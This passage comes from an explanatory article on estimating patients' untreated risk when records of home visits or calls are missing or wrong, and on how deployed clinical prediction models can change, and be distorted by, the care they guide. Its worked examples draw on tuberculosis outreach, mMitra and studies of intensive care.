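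Statisticians call this differential measurement error. Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, show how little researchers can learn from data with this kind of error. Their example is a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where 148 groups of citizens discussed public spending under randomly assigned leaders. The original researchers studied whether leaders steered groups towards their own preferences, but they asked leaders about those preferences about a week after the discussions. By then, some leaders may have adopted their group's view, or claimed to share it to look effective.

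One question was whether to spend money on village roads or roads between major centres. Groups were 19 percentage points more likely to choose the major roads if their leader reported preferring them. Imai and Yamamoto found that under weak assumptions the true effect could be anything from −86 to +100 points. Even under their strongest assumptions, the range included zero and its upper limit was 19 points. Errors unrelated to the outcome tend to make an effect look too small, but here the errors could have made it look too large.

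Information about the true share of treated groups can reverse the estimated effect. In a survey before the forum, 19% of citizens preferred the major roads. If the same share of leaders did, the effect was between −75 and −46 points, the opposite of what the reported preferences suggested. Imai and Yamamoto call this assumption tenuous, since leaders may differ from other citizens. For an outreach programme, the equivalent figure is the share of patients who had visits, so an audit that establishes only that share could still change a conclusion drawn from the log.

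They also calculated how much misreporting it would take to overturn each finding. The apparent effect was larger for a question about hospitals (50 points) than for one about schools (35 points). But the conclusion that leaders had a positive influence held only up to a combined error rate of 14% for hospitals, compared with 25% for schools. Even a large difference between logged and unlogged patients may therefore be sensitive to recording errors.

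### Two imperfect records of the same visit

In a June 2026 revision of their paper, Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that analysts can get a single answer instead of a range if they have two suitable records. The first is a surrogate record of the treatment, and the second only has to be associated with the treatment. If the hidden treatment is mask wearing, the first could be people's reports of their own mask use, and the second could be whether they recently bought masks. For home visits, the two records might be a contact log and the worker's travel claims.

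The method needs four assumptions, which for home visits are:

1. Among patients with the same recorded features, who gets a visit doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome, and every kind of patient has some chance of a visit and some chance of none.
2. The outcome, the log and the travel claims are each related to whether the patient had a visit.
3. Among patients with the same features and the same visit status, the outcome, the log and the claims are unrelated to one another.
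4. The log is better than guessing. For example, visited patients are more likely than unvisited patients to have an entry.

In the simplest case, all patients have the same features and every variable is yes or no. The seven unknowns are the coverage and the six rates of bad outcomes, log entries and travel claims among visited and unvisited patients. The data sort patients into eight combinations of outcome, log and claim. Because the eight shares must add up to 100%, only seven are independent, which is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns.

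Suppose workers visited 500 of 1,000 patients. The risk is 10% for visited patients and 40% for unvisited ones. Workers log 60% of their visits and mistakenly log visits for 10% of unvisited patients. They file travel claims for 80% of visited patients and 20% of unvisited ones. The analyst knows none of this and sees only the first two columns of numbers in this table.

| Outcome and travel claim | All patients | Patients with a log entry | Entries minus 10% of all | Entries minus 60% of all |
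|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, claim | 80 | 28 | 20 | −20 |
| Bad outcome, no claim | 170 | 22 | 5 | −80 |
| Good outcome, claim | 420 | 222 | 180 | −30 |
| Good outcome, no claim | 330 | 78 | 45 | −120 |

The key step is to subtract some fraction, λ, of the first column from the second. If λ is the share of unvisited patients who have an entry, the unvisited patients cancel out and the remaining numbers come only from visited patients. By the third assumption, the outcome and the travel claims are unrelated among visited patients. The four remaining numbers must then have equal cross-products, meaning that the first times the fourth equals the second times the third:

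(28 − 80λ) × (78 − 330λ) = (22 − 170λ) × (222 − 420λ)

Multiplying this out and simplifying gives

λ² − 0.7λ + 0.06 = 0

The solutions are 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.1, the cross-products are 20 × 45 and 5 × 180, which both equal 900. Of the 250 patients' worth of numbers left in that column, 25 are bad outcomes, so visited patients have a 10% risk. At 0.6 the visited patients cancel out instead, and the last column gives a risk of 100 ÷ 250, or 40%, for unvisited patients. (All its numbers are negative, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

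Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen write the same step with matrices. They arrange each of the first two columns as a two-by-two table and multiply the table for logged patients by the inverse of the table for all patients. The eigenvalues of the product are the two values of λ, and its eigenvectors contain the outcome rates.

The algebra gives two groups, one with entries for 60% of patients and one with entries for 10%, but doesn't show which group had the visits. Under the fourth assumption, visited patients are more likely to have an entry, so they are the 60% group. The overall risk of 25% is halfway between the two groups' risks of 10% and 40%, so workers visited half the patients. An analyst who trusted the log would have estimated a risk of 14% with a visit and 31% without one.

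With real samples and many features, solving the equations directly can produce impossible probabilities. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen instead start from rough values of all seven unknowns and adjust them together in small steps. In simulations where the surrogate was right about 82% of the time, their estimate of a treatment's effect on a yes-or-no outcome was off by less than one percentage point on average. Treating the surrogate as the truth gave an error of about 12.5 points, which did not shrink when the sample grew from 500 people to 2,000. However, the simulated data met all the method's assumptions.

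Their real application is to Alzheimer's disease, not outreach. The hidden "treatment" is having the disease, which doctors can't diagnose with certainty, and the outcome is the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. For 1,172 people, they used a short memory test as the surrogate and a test of whether people knew the time and place as the second indicator. Using the official diagnosis as the surrogate would have broken the third assumption, because doctors base the diagnosis partly on such tests.

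The study estimates that the disease reduces hippocampal volume by 1,652 cubic millimetres in women and 1,345 in men. An ordinary regression using the diagnosis gave 1,162 and 971. The larger figures may be closer to the truth, since errors in diagnosis tend to hide part of an effect. But people with more advanced disease probably do worse on both tests and have a smaller hippocampus, which could make the method exaggerate the effect. Nobody knows these patients' true disease status, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

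### Applying the method to calls and visits

Outreach data are likely to violate the third assumption because the same worker often produces both records. Suppose half of the patients in the example have a diligent worker, who logs 90% of visits and claims travel for 95%, and the others have a careless one, who logs 30% and claims for 65%. The averages are still 60% and 80%, but visited patients with a log entry are now more likely than those without one to have a travel claim. The same calculation gives an untreated risk of 37% instead of 40%, and coverage of 43% instead of 50%. This is still better than trusting the log, but the error would grow if diligent workers' visits also helped patients more.

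The analyst would get no warning of the error, because with seven unknowns and seven quantities, the wrong answer fits the data exactly and no information is left to test it.

If the data include which worker was responsible for each patient, the analyst can solve the equations separately for each worker, which removes the error in this example. This wouldn't help if the same worker kept better records on quiet days. It is safer to use two records from different sources, such as the worker's log and the patient's recollection. In place of the second record, the analyst can use something that makes a visit more likely, such as whether the nurse was on duty, as long as it affects the outcome only through visits.

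The yes-or-no model also leaves out how many visits a patient had and how long they lasted. A patient who had five long visits is more likely to appear in both records than a patient who had one short visit, and probably benefited more. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen leave treatments with several levels to future work.

The first assumption is even harder to defend, because workers act on information that isn't in the data. In the example of patients with hidden risks of 60% and 20%, visited patients had an observed risk of 26% and unvisited patients 28%. Even if the method recovered both figures perfectly, an analyst would conclude that visits barely help and that the untreated risk is 28%, when it is 40%. The method can at best replace the missing treatment record, and it doesn't remove confounding by indication. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records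 research* (2025) addresses that confounding, using indirect measures of a missing confounder rather than of a missing treatment.

The 26% and 28% would also be hard to recover in this example, because the method separates visited from unvisited patients partly by their outcomes, and skilled targeting has made those outcomes almost the same. With travel claims as informative as before, an analyst would need roughly 20,000 patients even to distinguish the link between claims and outcomes from chance. A third record of visits could replace the outcome in the calculation if it was unrelated to the other two in the way the third assumption requires.

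If the analyst can recover the two risks, a trial can supply the missing piece:

untreated risk = coverage × visited patients' risk ÷ (1 − relative reduction) + (1 − coverage) × unvisited patients' risk

If a trial shows that visits halve the risk, the visited patients' 26% would have been 52% without them. Averaging this with the unvisited patients' 28% gives the correct 40%. Unlike simple back-calculation, this formula works even though the workers chose the sicker patients. It assumes that visits reduce risk by the same proportion in the patients whom workers choose as in the trial.

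The trial may have been too short to measure the outcome that matters. A trial of home visits might count missed doses for a month, while the tuberculosis register records missed doses and six-month outcomes but not visits. Hung and Chen (2026) combine data of this kind in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*. The trial shows how the treatment changes the short-term result, and the records show how the short-term result affects the long-term one. They use additional measurements to correct for unrecorded traits, such as motivation, that influence both results. Applied to Job Corps, an American job training programme, their method produced estimates close to the results of the actual experiment.

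The method assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term result. A home visit might not meet that condition. If the health worker notices that a patient is seriously ill and sends him to hospital, this may save his life without changing how many doses he missed.

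## Recording and randomising interventions

The estimates described so far all make up for missing records of whether anyone called or visited the patient. Starting to record these contacts won't repair a programme's old data, but it will let analysts tell treated patients from untreated ones in the new data. If the programme also assigns some contacts at random, analysts can measure the contacts' effect without knowing why health workers would have chosen one patient over another.

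### What a contact log needs to contain

| Entry | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The patient's identifier | Links the contact to the patient's features and outcome |
| Date and time | Shows whether the contact came before the prediction or between the prediction and the outcome |
| Type of contact | Lets a model treat texts as background care and home visits as the decision |
| Whether the worker reached the patient | Separates a conversation from an unanswered call |
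| Why the worker chose the patient | Allows a comparison with unvisited patients who gave the same cause for concern |

The reason for an intervention is the hardest entry to get right. If a nurse notes "drinking again" only for the patients she visits, the analyst can't identify unvisited patients who were also drinking to compare them with. She would have to rate her concern about every patient before deciding whom to visit, perhaps weekly on a scale from 0 to 3.

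An automated system's reason for intervening can also be wrong. *Qualitative study exploring the feasibility of using medication monitors* reports that, according to South African clinic staff, some tuberculosis patients got incorrect text messages because of delays in the system. If someone later corrects the dose record, such a text will seem to have had no cause. The log should therefore keep what the system showed when it sent the message.

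A blank in the record is ambiguous unless workers also log the visits they planned. *Development of a tool for assessing quality of comprehensive care* describes a form for observers who accompany South African community health workers. The form has space for the start time and GPS coordinates of each visit, and for the reason a planned visit did not take place, such as no adult being at home.

Analysts also need a list of everyone who could have had contact with a health worker. In *Assessing Community Health Information Systems*, Hirvonen, Berhane and Assefa (2020) listed 10,318 children under two in food-insecure areas of Ethiopia and found only 36% of them in the local health posts' records. An analyst who started from those records would have no data on the other 64%, whether or not a health worker had visited them.

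### Records that take little staff time

A phone system can log calls without anyone typing in the details. mMitra, an Indian programme run by the charity ARMMAN, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, had records of about 70 million call attempts to 329,489 women who joined in 2018, including each call's date and length and whether it connected. A clinic could log its staff's calls in the same way, as long as staff don't use their own mobiles. But a connected call may not have reached the patient. ARMMAN's staff had found that when messages to a number were almost never listened to, the number often belonged to the wrong person.

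Software can also search clinical notes for phrases such as "phoned patient". This adds no work for staff, but it finds only what somebody wrote down. At the Kentucky practice described earlier, where 5% of callers' charts contained a telephone note, the search would have missed nearly every call.

For home visits, a phone with GPS can confirm that the worker was at the house. *The Equity Impact of Universal Home Visits to Pregnant Women* (Cockcroft, Belaid and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme in Bauchi State, Nigeria, that paid its visitors according to the records they submitted from these phones. At first 16% of the records were invalid. The share fell below 1% after managers showed the visitors that they could track visits and spot bad records. Checking the flagged records took a lot of staff time until the team installed software that stopped the phones from sending them.

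Paying for records gives workers a reason to log every visit, but also to log very short ones. Cockcroft and colleagues warn that digital monitoring can become intrusive surveillance of workers. Patients may also object. Madden and colleagues report that some people with tuberculosis gave false addresses to avoid home visits because of the stigma.

Automatically collected data can be less complete than what workers type. *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and implementation fidelity* reports that 76.1% of 2,452 households in a South African outreach app had GPS coordinates. Workers had filled in most of the health questions for about 94–96% of the 2,129 households they assessed.

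In the five-country tuberculosis trials, the platform logged every text message automatically, but staff had to enter other interventions themselves. Clinics spent an average of 4 minutes a day on the platform in the Philippines and 18 in Tanzania, so Tanzania's high count of home visits may partly reflect more time spent recording them. In the Philippines, staff entered more than half of the manually recorded doses over a week late, which is too late for a model that predicts the coming week. Staff in Ukraine resented having to confirm missed doses that the platform had already marked as missed.

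### Correcting the rest from a fully logged sample

A programme that can't log every contact for all patients can do it for a random sample of them. Random sampling avoids the bias in the earlier example, where the log left out half of the visits to patients who did well. The 700 patients without an entry had 200 bad outcomes and 500 good ones, and subtraction gave an untreated risk of 27% instead of 40%.

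Suppose the sample shows that, among patients without an entry, workers had visited 40% of those who did well and none of those who did badly. The analyst can then remove 200 visited patients from the 500 with good outcomes. That leaves 500 unvisited patients, 200 of whom had bad outcomes, which gives the correct untreated risk of 40%. If the share visited was estimated from 100 patients who did well, it has a margin of error of about 10 points, which puts the untreated risk between 36% and 44%.

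*How valid are women's reports of the antenatal health services they receive* gives an idea of how much work observation takes. The researchers assigned an observer to each of 20 community health workers in Gombe State, Nigeria, for two weeks, and expected to see about 400 home visits. Workers may keep better records while someone is watching, so the patient audit described earlier is a useful check.

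### Estimating the risk without a visit

With a usable log, an analyst can estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment option. These steps apply the recommendations of van Geloven and colleagues to home visits:

1. Define the decision and its date. For example, on the day a patient starts tuberculosis treatment, should a worker plan to visit him in the next month? Follow-up starts on that day for everyone.
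2. State the treatment option exactly. "No visit today" is different from "no visit this month", because a patient with no visit today may get one tomorrow.
3. Choose predictors that staff will know on that day. Separately, list everything that led workers to visit, including later events. A variable can be on the second list without being a predictor.
4. Follow each patient until the first visit, then stop counting him. Statisticians call this censoring.
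5. Give more weight to the unvisited patients who most resemble the visited ones.
6. Fit the model to the weighted data, and test it on weighted data too.

The weight in step 5 is

weight = 1 ÷ (probability of staying unvisited in period 1 × … × probability of staying unvisited in period K)

where each probability depends on what the worker knew by then. A patient with an 80% chance of staying unvisited in the first week and a 50% chance in the second has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. He stands for himself and for one and a half similar patients who had a visit.

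In the earlier example of 1,000 identical-looking patients, removing the visited ones left 100 with an untreated risk of 60% and 400 with a risk of 20%, so the estimate was 28% instead of 40%. Now suppose the high-risk patients had begun to miss doses before the visits, and the records include those missed doses. Workers visited 80% of the high-risk patients, so each unvisited one gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. They visited 20% of the low-risk patients, so each unvisited one gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The weighted sample again has 500 high-risk patients, with 300 bad outcomes, and 500 low-risk patients, with 100, so the estimate is 40%.

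Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, use a version that keeps the treated patients:

weight = product over all periods k of P(Aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀) ÷ P(Aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ)

Aₖ is the treatment the patient had in period k, X₀ is the features at the time of prediction, and X₁ to Xₖ are later measurements. The numerator keeps the weights from becoming very large. In the example, the numerator is 0.5 for every unvisited patient, so the weights become 2.5 and 0.625 and the answer is still 40%. The analyst then fits a marginal structural model, with the initial features and the treatment in every period as predictors, and sets all the treatments to "no" to get the untreated risk.

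Adding the later measurements as predictors is not an alternative, because they are unknown on the day of the prediction. They would also hide part of the treatment's benefit, as respiratory disease hid part of smoking's harm in the Covid-19 model.

### A simulation, statins and prostate cancer

Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. Each dataset had 10,000 patients with one risk factor, such as cholesterol, measured at two times. Half the patients were treated at each time, mostly those with higher readings, and each treatment halved the odds of a bad outcome. The researchers then counted how many patients each model placed above a 40% risk in a population with no treatment. These are the results when treatment did not change the risk factor itself.

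| Model | Patients above the 40% threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Uses only patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a predictor | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

The researchers take 29.2% as the correct figure, because only the marginal structural model's predictions matched the outcomes of untreated patients. A doctor who relied on the first model would have offered treatment to only about a tenth of the patients who qualified. The errors were smaller when only a fifth of patients were being treated at each time point.

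With a single risk factor, all four models rank untreated patients in the same order, so the simulation tests only the percentages they predict. The simulated doctors also base their choices entirely on recorded information, so the method's main assumption is true by design.

The team also used the records of nearly 3 million patients in England, 5.7% of whom started a statin during follow-up. Under the marginal structural model, 26.2% of patients had a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10%, compared with 22.6% under a model that didn't account for statins started later. Statins probably don't explain all of this gap. The marginal structural model estimated that they cut the yearly odds of a cardiovascular event by only about 10%, and such a small effect in so few patients would barely change the average risk. Much of the gap may arise because the marginal structural model also corrected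 for patients who left the database, while the other model did not.

Trials have generally found larger benefits from statins, so some confounding by indication probably remained. The researchers also counted patients who had stopped taking statins as still taking them, which would make the drugs look less effective.

Zugna and colleagues used a different method, the g-formula, for the prostate cancer patients described earlier. They estimated each man's chance, month by month, that his cancer would spread or that he would die of another cause, given his features and whether he had already had surgery. They then simulated 7,090 men who never had surgery. Death from another cause is a competing risk because a man who dies of a heart attack can't later have his cancer spread.

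Over five years, the cancer spread in 7.4% of the simulated men and 6.8% of the real ones. The difference in deaths from other causes was larger, at 14.9% of the simulated men and 11.7% of the real ones, and these extra deaths left fewer men whose cancer had time to spread. If the extra deaths appeared only because surgeons had chosen healthier men, as the researchers suspect, the 7.4% is probably a little too low. Compared with the model that ignored surgery, the new model moved 7.1% of the men to a higher risk band and 4.5% to a lower one.

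The study's margins of error are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about the effect of surgery, which the researchers had to estimate from only 48 men whose cancer spread.

### When nobody recorded the reason

In the weighting example, missed doses explained the workers' choices. Suppose instead that the workers had acted on something they heard over the phone and never recorded. Every patient would then appear to have had a 50% chance of a visit, so every unvisited patient would get a weight of 2 and the estimate would stay at 28%, even with a perfect log of visits.

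The g-formula has the same weakness. Zugna and colleagues checked that their models reproduced the real cohort's results when surgery went ahead as it had in practice. This check can reveal a badly fitted model but not a missing reason for surgery, because a model can match what happened under the old treatment policy and still be wrong about what would happen without it.

As in the simulated tests described earlier, weighting also becomes unreliable when workers visit nearly every patient of a certain kind. A patient who had a 99% chance of a visit and didn't get one counts as 100 patients, so the estimate depends heavily on that one patient's outcome. If the log has gaps, the analyst still needs to apply the hidden-treatment methods first.

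### Showing the expected care beside the risk

A developer who can't estimate untreated risk can at least show what care a score assumes. In *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, Loreaux, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network to predict both death in intensive care and 13 interventions, such as ventilation, transfusions and drugs to raise blood pressure. The network used the first 24 hours of data from 18,335 stays at a Boston hospital. Its discrimination was 0.82 for death and, across the interventions, ranged from 0.63 for ventilation to 0.96 for muscle-paralysing drugs.

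In one example, two men in their early eighties had just had heart bypass surgery, and both had risk scores in the lowest tenth. The model predicted that one would need mainly diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and that the other would need a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure. The second man did have a more complicated stay. A doctor who saw only the two scores could not have known that the second man's low risk depended on much more treatment.

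In the example of groups A and B, such a display would show a 13% risk with a 90% chance of a home visit for group A, and a 15% risk with no visit for group B. A manager would have good reason not to move the visits. But the display doesn't show group A's 40% risk without visits, and it can include only interventions that somebody recorded. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested whether such a display helps clinicians.

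### Choosing patients by lottery

If visits are assigned at random, the unvisited patients are on average like the visited ones, including in ways nobody recorded. Van Geloven and colleagues say that trials are the only setting in which ordinary prediction methods can give valid risk estimates under each treatment option. They add that trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Participants may also drop out or not follow their assigned treatment, and then analysts again need causal methods such as weighting.

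A clinic can also run a lottery as part of its normal work. Suppose it has time for 200 visits a month. Workers use 150 for the patients they are most worried about, and the clinic assigns the other 50 at random among the next 200 patients, who all seem in similar need, so each has a 25% chance of a visit. The 150 patients who are not drawn show the risk without a visit that month, and comparing them with the 50 who are drawn shows how much a visit helps.

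If the unvisited patients' risk is around 30%, one month's lottery can estimate it to within about seven percentage points, and a year of monthly lotteries, each with new patients, to within about two. The results apply to the patients workers are unsure about, for whom a model could help most, but not to those workers always visit.

A monthly lottery can't measure risk over six months without visits, because a patient who isn't picked in March may get a visit in April. To measure it, the programme needs a held-out group, a random set of patients who receive no outreach for the whole period.

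### Service calls in mMitra

mMitra has both a log of its calls and held-out groups. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, review a project that ran from 2020 to 2025 to decide which women its staff should phone. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months. Staff call some of them to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out problems. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, so the phone system records the outcome as well.

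For each woman and week, the researchers know whether she was engaged, whether staff called her and whether she was engaged the following week. The 99DOTS data from Mumbai did not include staff calls. The researchers use the women's records to estimate how likely a woman is to be engaged next week with a call and without one. An algorithm then ranks women by how much a call would add to their future engagement, rather than by their risk of dropping out.

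Even a complete log contains little information about how most women respond to a call. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023) note that over 80% of the women in their studies never received one. The researchers therefore group women who behave alike without calls and pool the data within each group. This assumes that women in the same group also respond alike to calls.

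The first large trial, in 2021, randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*). In one group, staff called only women who asked for a call. In the other two, they called about 225 women a week, chosen by the algorithm in one group and in order of enrolment in the other. The callers didn't know which group a woman was in. Over seven weeks, engagement fell in all three groups. The drop, added up over the weeks, was 32% smaller with the algorithm's calls than without calls. Calls in order of enrolment made it only 5% smaller, which could easily be chance.

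The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how wrong a risk model would be if it ignored the calls, though the trial did not measure this error. The algorithm's calls prevented 622 weekly drops among 7,668 women over seven weeks, or about 1.2 per 100 women per week. Ignoring them would have changed the average predicted risk by only about a percentage point. The error would have been larger for the kinds of women the algorithm selected most often. All of its first-week calls went to women who weren't engaged, from just four of its 40 groups.

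Two follow-up tests in 2022, with 44,000 and 15,000 women, found no significant benefit from the algorithm's calls. *Decisions and Deployment* doesn't mention them. It reports a later trial with 9,000 women, in which a version trained directly on the quality of its decisions reduced the drop in engagement by 31%, compared with 10% for the older version. Without held-out groups, ARMMAN could not have told in which years the algorithm's calls helped, because engagement changes over time anyway.

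### Comparing the right women

Randomisation alone doesn't make every later comparison fair. In a trial where staff call a fifth of the women, comparing whole groups dilutes the effect, but comparing called with uncalled women reintroduces selection bias. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) proposes running the same selection rule on the held-out group to identify the women it would have selected, then comparing them with the women selected for calls. In the 9,000-woman trial, this method showed a significant effect for calls made in the first weeks, and the effect seemed to last.

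The comparison should include women who didn't answer. In a 2020 pilot, Nishtala and colleagues found that 37.6% of the women in the group that staff tried to call were highly engaged afterwards, compared with 23.3% of those in the held-out group. Among the women staff reached, it was 43.6%. But whatever kept a woman from answering, such as a bad connection, may also have kept her from hearing the messages, so it isn't fair to compare the 43.6% with the held-out group's 23.3%. If unanswered calls have no effect, an analyst can estimate the effect on the women who answered by dividing the difference between the two full groups by the share reached. For example, a difference of 8 points with 80% reached means an effect of 10 points.

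Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, did not follow this approach when they studied whether the calls changed women's health behaviour. Their trial had 34,453 women, and the algorithm picked 4,495 in each half. Staff reached 3,469 of the women they called, and only those women from the called group were eligible for the later survey. The held-out list still included women who would not have answered a service call. The researchers reduced this imbalance by matching women with similar priority scores, and everyone in the comparison had at least answered the survey call.

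In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who were called were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the others. With 23 survey questions, about one difference this large would be likely by chance. The clearest difference was on the question about the baby's birth weight. The "correct" answer was that the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, and 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight, though the researchers present the difference as better knowledge. The third cohort showed no significant benefit.

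### Who goes without a call

A held-out group denies help to people who may need it. The usual defence is that staff are too scarce to help most people anyway, and this was a good defence in mMitra's 2021 trial. Before the trial, the standard service included calls only for women who asked, and staff had time to call only about a fifth of the women in each calling group. All the women kept getting the recorded messages and could still ask for a call.

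The reply was weaker by 2024, when the algorithm was already in routine use. It would normally have selected the 4,495 women on the held-out list for calls from staff. Staff could call other women instead, so the total number of calls need not have fallen, but the algorithm ranked those women lower. ARMMAN's ethics board approved the trial, and the women gave verbal consent.

A lottery does harm whenever workers or a model could predict which patients would benefit more. Suppose a lottery assigns 100 visits within a group in which a visit prevents 0.20 bad outcomes on average. If workers could have found 100 patients in the group for whom it prevents 0.25, the lottery causes five extra bad outcomes. The harm is close to zero when nobody can predict who would benefit more, which is also when the programme has the most to learn. Five extra missed health messages may be acceptable, but five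 extra deaths from tuberculosis would not be, and a programme should let workers visit anyone who seems to be in danger. Workers should log each such exception, and analysts should keep the patient in the group the lottery assigned, because moving him would bring the workers' judgement back into the comparison.

Scarcity doesn't justify withholding something cheap, such as an automatic text, or leaving staff idle to keep the held-out group without the intervention. A programme that is going to expand anyway can randomise the order in which places get the service. The Nigerian trial did this with home visits, starting them in two more wards each year and using the wards still waiting as the comparison. The last two of the eight wards never got visits, although the state government has promised a routine service once it has the money.

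## What happens once the model directs care

Suppose the manager in the earlier example adopts the biased score. It gives group B a risk of 15% and group A a risk of 13%, because workers had been visiting 90% of group A. The next year's records will depend on how staff respond.

If a programme follows the score and moves its visits from group A to group B, bad outcomes rise from 13% to 40% in group A and fall from 15% to 5% in group B. Anyone who compares the groups will see that the model ranks them in the wrong order. But if the programme counts outcomes only among the patients it visits, it will report a success, because group B's risk has fallen by two thirds.

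If workers distrust the score and keep visiting group A, the risks stay at 13% and 15%, as the model predicted. Their visits protect the patients but also make the score look correct. The manager may then make following the score compulsory, or an experienced worker may leave and a replacement who doesn't know the patients may follow it. Clinicians often disagree with such tools. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which predicts when patients on a Toronto hospital's medical wards will deteriorate, and the clinicians disagreed with 34.

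A score can also prompt new help that nobody logs. Suppose a clinic starts phoning everyone who scores above 20%, and a call halves a patient's risk. Patients with a 30% risk get a call, and 15% of them have a bad outcome. If the developers retrain the model on data from this period, it will score these patients at 15%. The clinic will then stop calling them, and their risk will go back up to 30%.

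### Accurate models that do harm

A harmful model can also become more accurate once staff start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and before the model was deployed, either everyone or no one received the treatment. Staff then treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, so treatment changes for only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its discrimination does not fall after deployment, and harmful if a group's outcomes get worse.

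Their example is a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it was helping.

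Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its discrimination is

½ × (share of survivors who have slow-growing tumours + share of deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours)

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Discrimination |
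|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71 |

The policy causes 20 extra deaths, and the model's discrimination improves because the gap between the groups has widened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran a numerical experiment with a range of treatment effects and found harmful cases in which discrimination rose by more than 0.1, as it does here.

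Only one group's outcomes change in this setting, so the change in discrimination shows whether those outcomes moved closer to the other group's or further away. Whether that movement is good or bad depends on who received treatment before.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
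| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table doesn't apply to the home visits because workers had been visiting only some patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work. They offer the table as a way to judge a model after it has been deployed without proper evaluation.

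A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survived. The researchers also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it did not change either group's average outcome, because each group's treatment either stayed the same or had no average effect. Good calibration after deployment therefore doesn't show that a model is helping.

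Retraining a model on outcomes that its predictions influenced can hide that influence. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates the blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. He and others like him are denied the machine and die, so the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. If the technology has improved in the meantime, nobody will find out, because these patients never receive it.

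Even a mistaken prediction can come true because clinicians act on it. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly classes a patient as terminally ill. Clinicians move him to palliative care, and he may die early as a result. If he does, the recorded death seems to confirm the prediction.

### Models that lose accuracy because they work

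*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes how a model can appear to get worse because it helps patients. If staff respond to high scores with effective care, high-risk patients do better than the model predicted. This happens faster when the model and the care are more effective. A hospital that judges the model by its accuracy may therefore withdraw it even though it is saving lives.

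Suppose nobody has been visiting patients in groups A and B, so a new model correctly predicts risks of 40% and 15%. Workers respond by visiting 900 of those in group A. The visits prevent 270 bad outcomes, but the model's discrimination falls from 0.66 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This table compares that result with the other cases.

| What happens after deployment | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Bad outcomes |
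|---|---|---|---|
| Workers start visiting group A | 0.66 | 0.48 | 270 fewer |
| Workers move existing visits from A to B | 0.52 | 0.25 | 169 more |
| Workers ignore the score | 0.52 | 0.52 | No change |
| Centre withdraws radiotherapy from fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more |

Discrimination falls in the best case and in one of the harmful ones, so a manager can't decide from the fall alone whether to keep the model. Calibration within each group is more informative because it shows whether patients did better or worse than predicted. Group A does much better than predicted in the first row (13% observed, 40% predicted) and much worse in the second (40% observed, 13% predicted). But a new drug or a change in the mix of patients could also produce either result.

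Lenert and colleagues recommend building the interventions into the model and monitoring its performance closely. However, developers can build in only the interventions they have a record of. Lenert and colleagues also warn that refitting the model to new data may not be the best response.

### Why retraining introduces bias

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain the problem with refitting. The first model estimates risk from a patient's features, and staff act on its scores. A second model, trained on the resulting data, estimates the risk that remains after staff have acted on the first model's scores. If the second model replaces the first, patients may no longer get the help reflected in its predictions.

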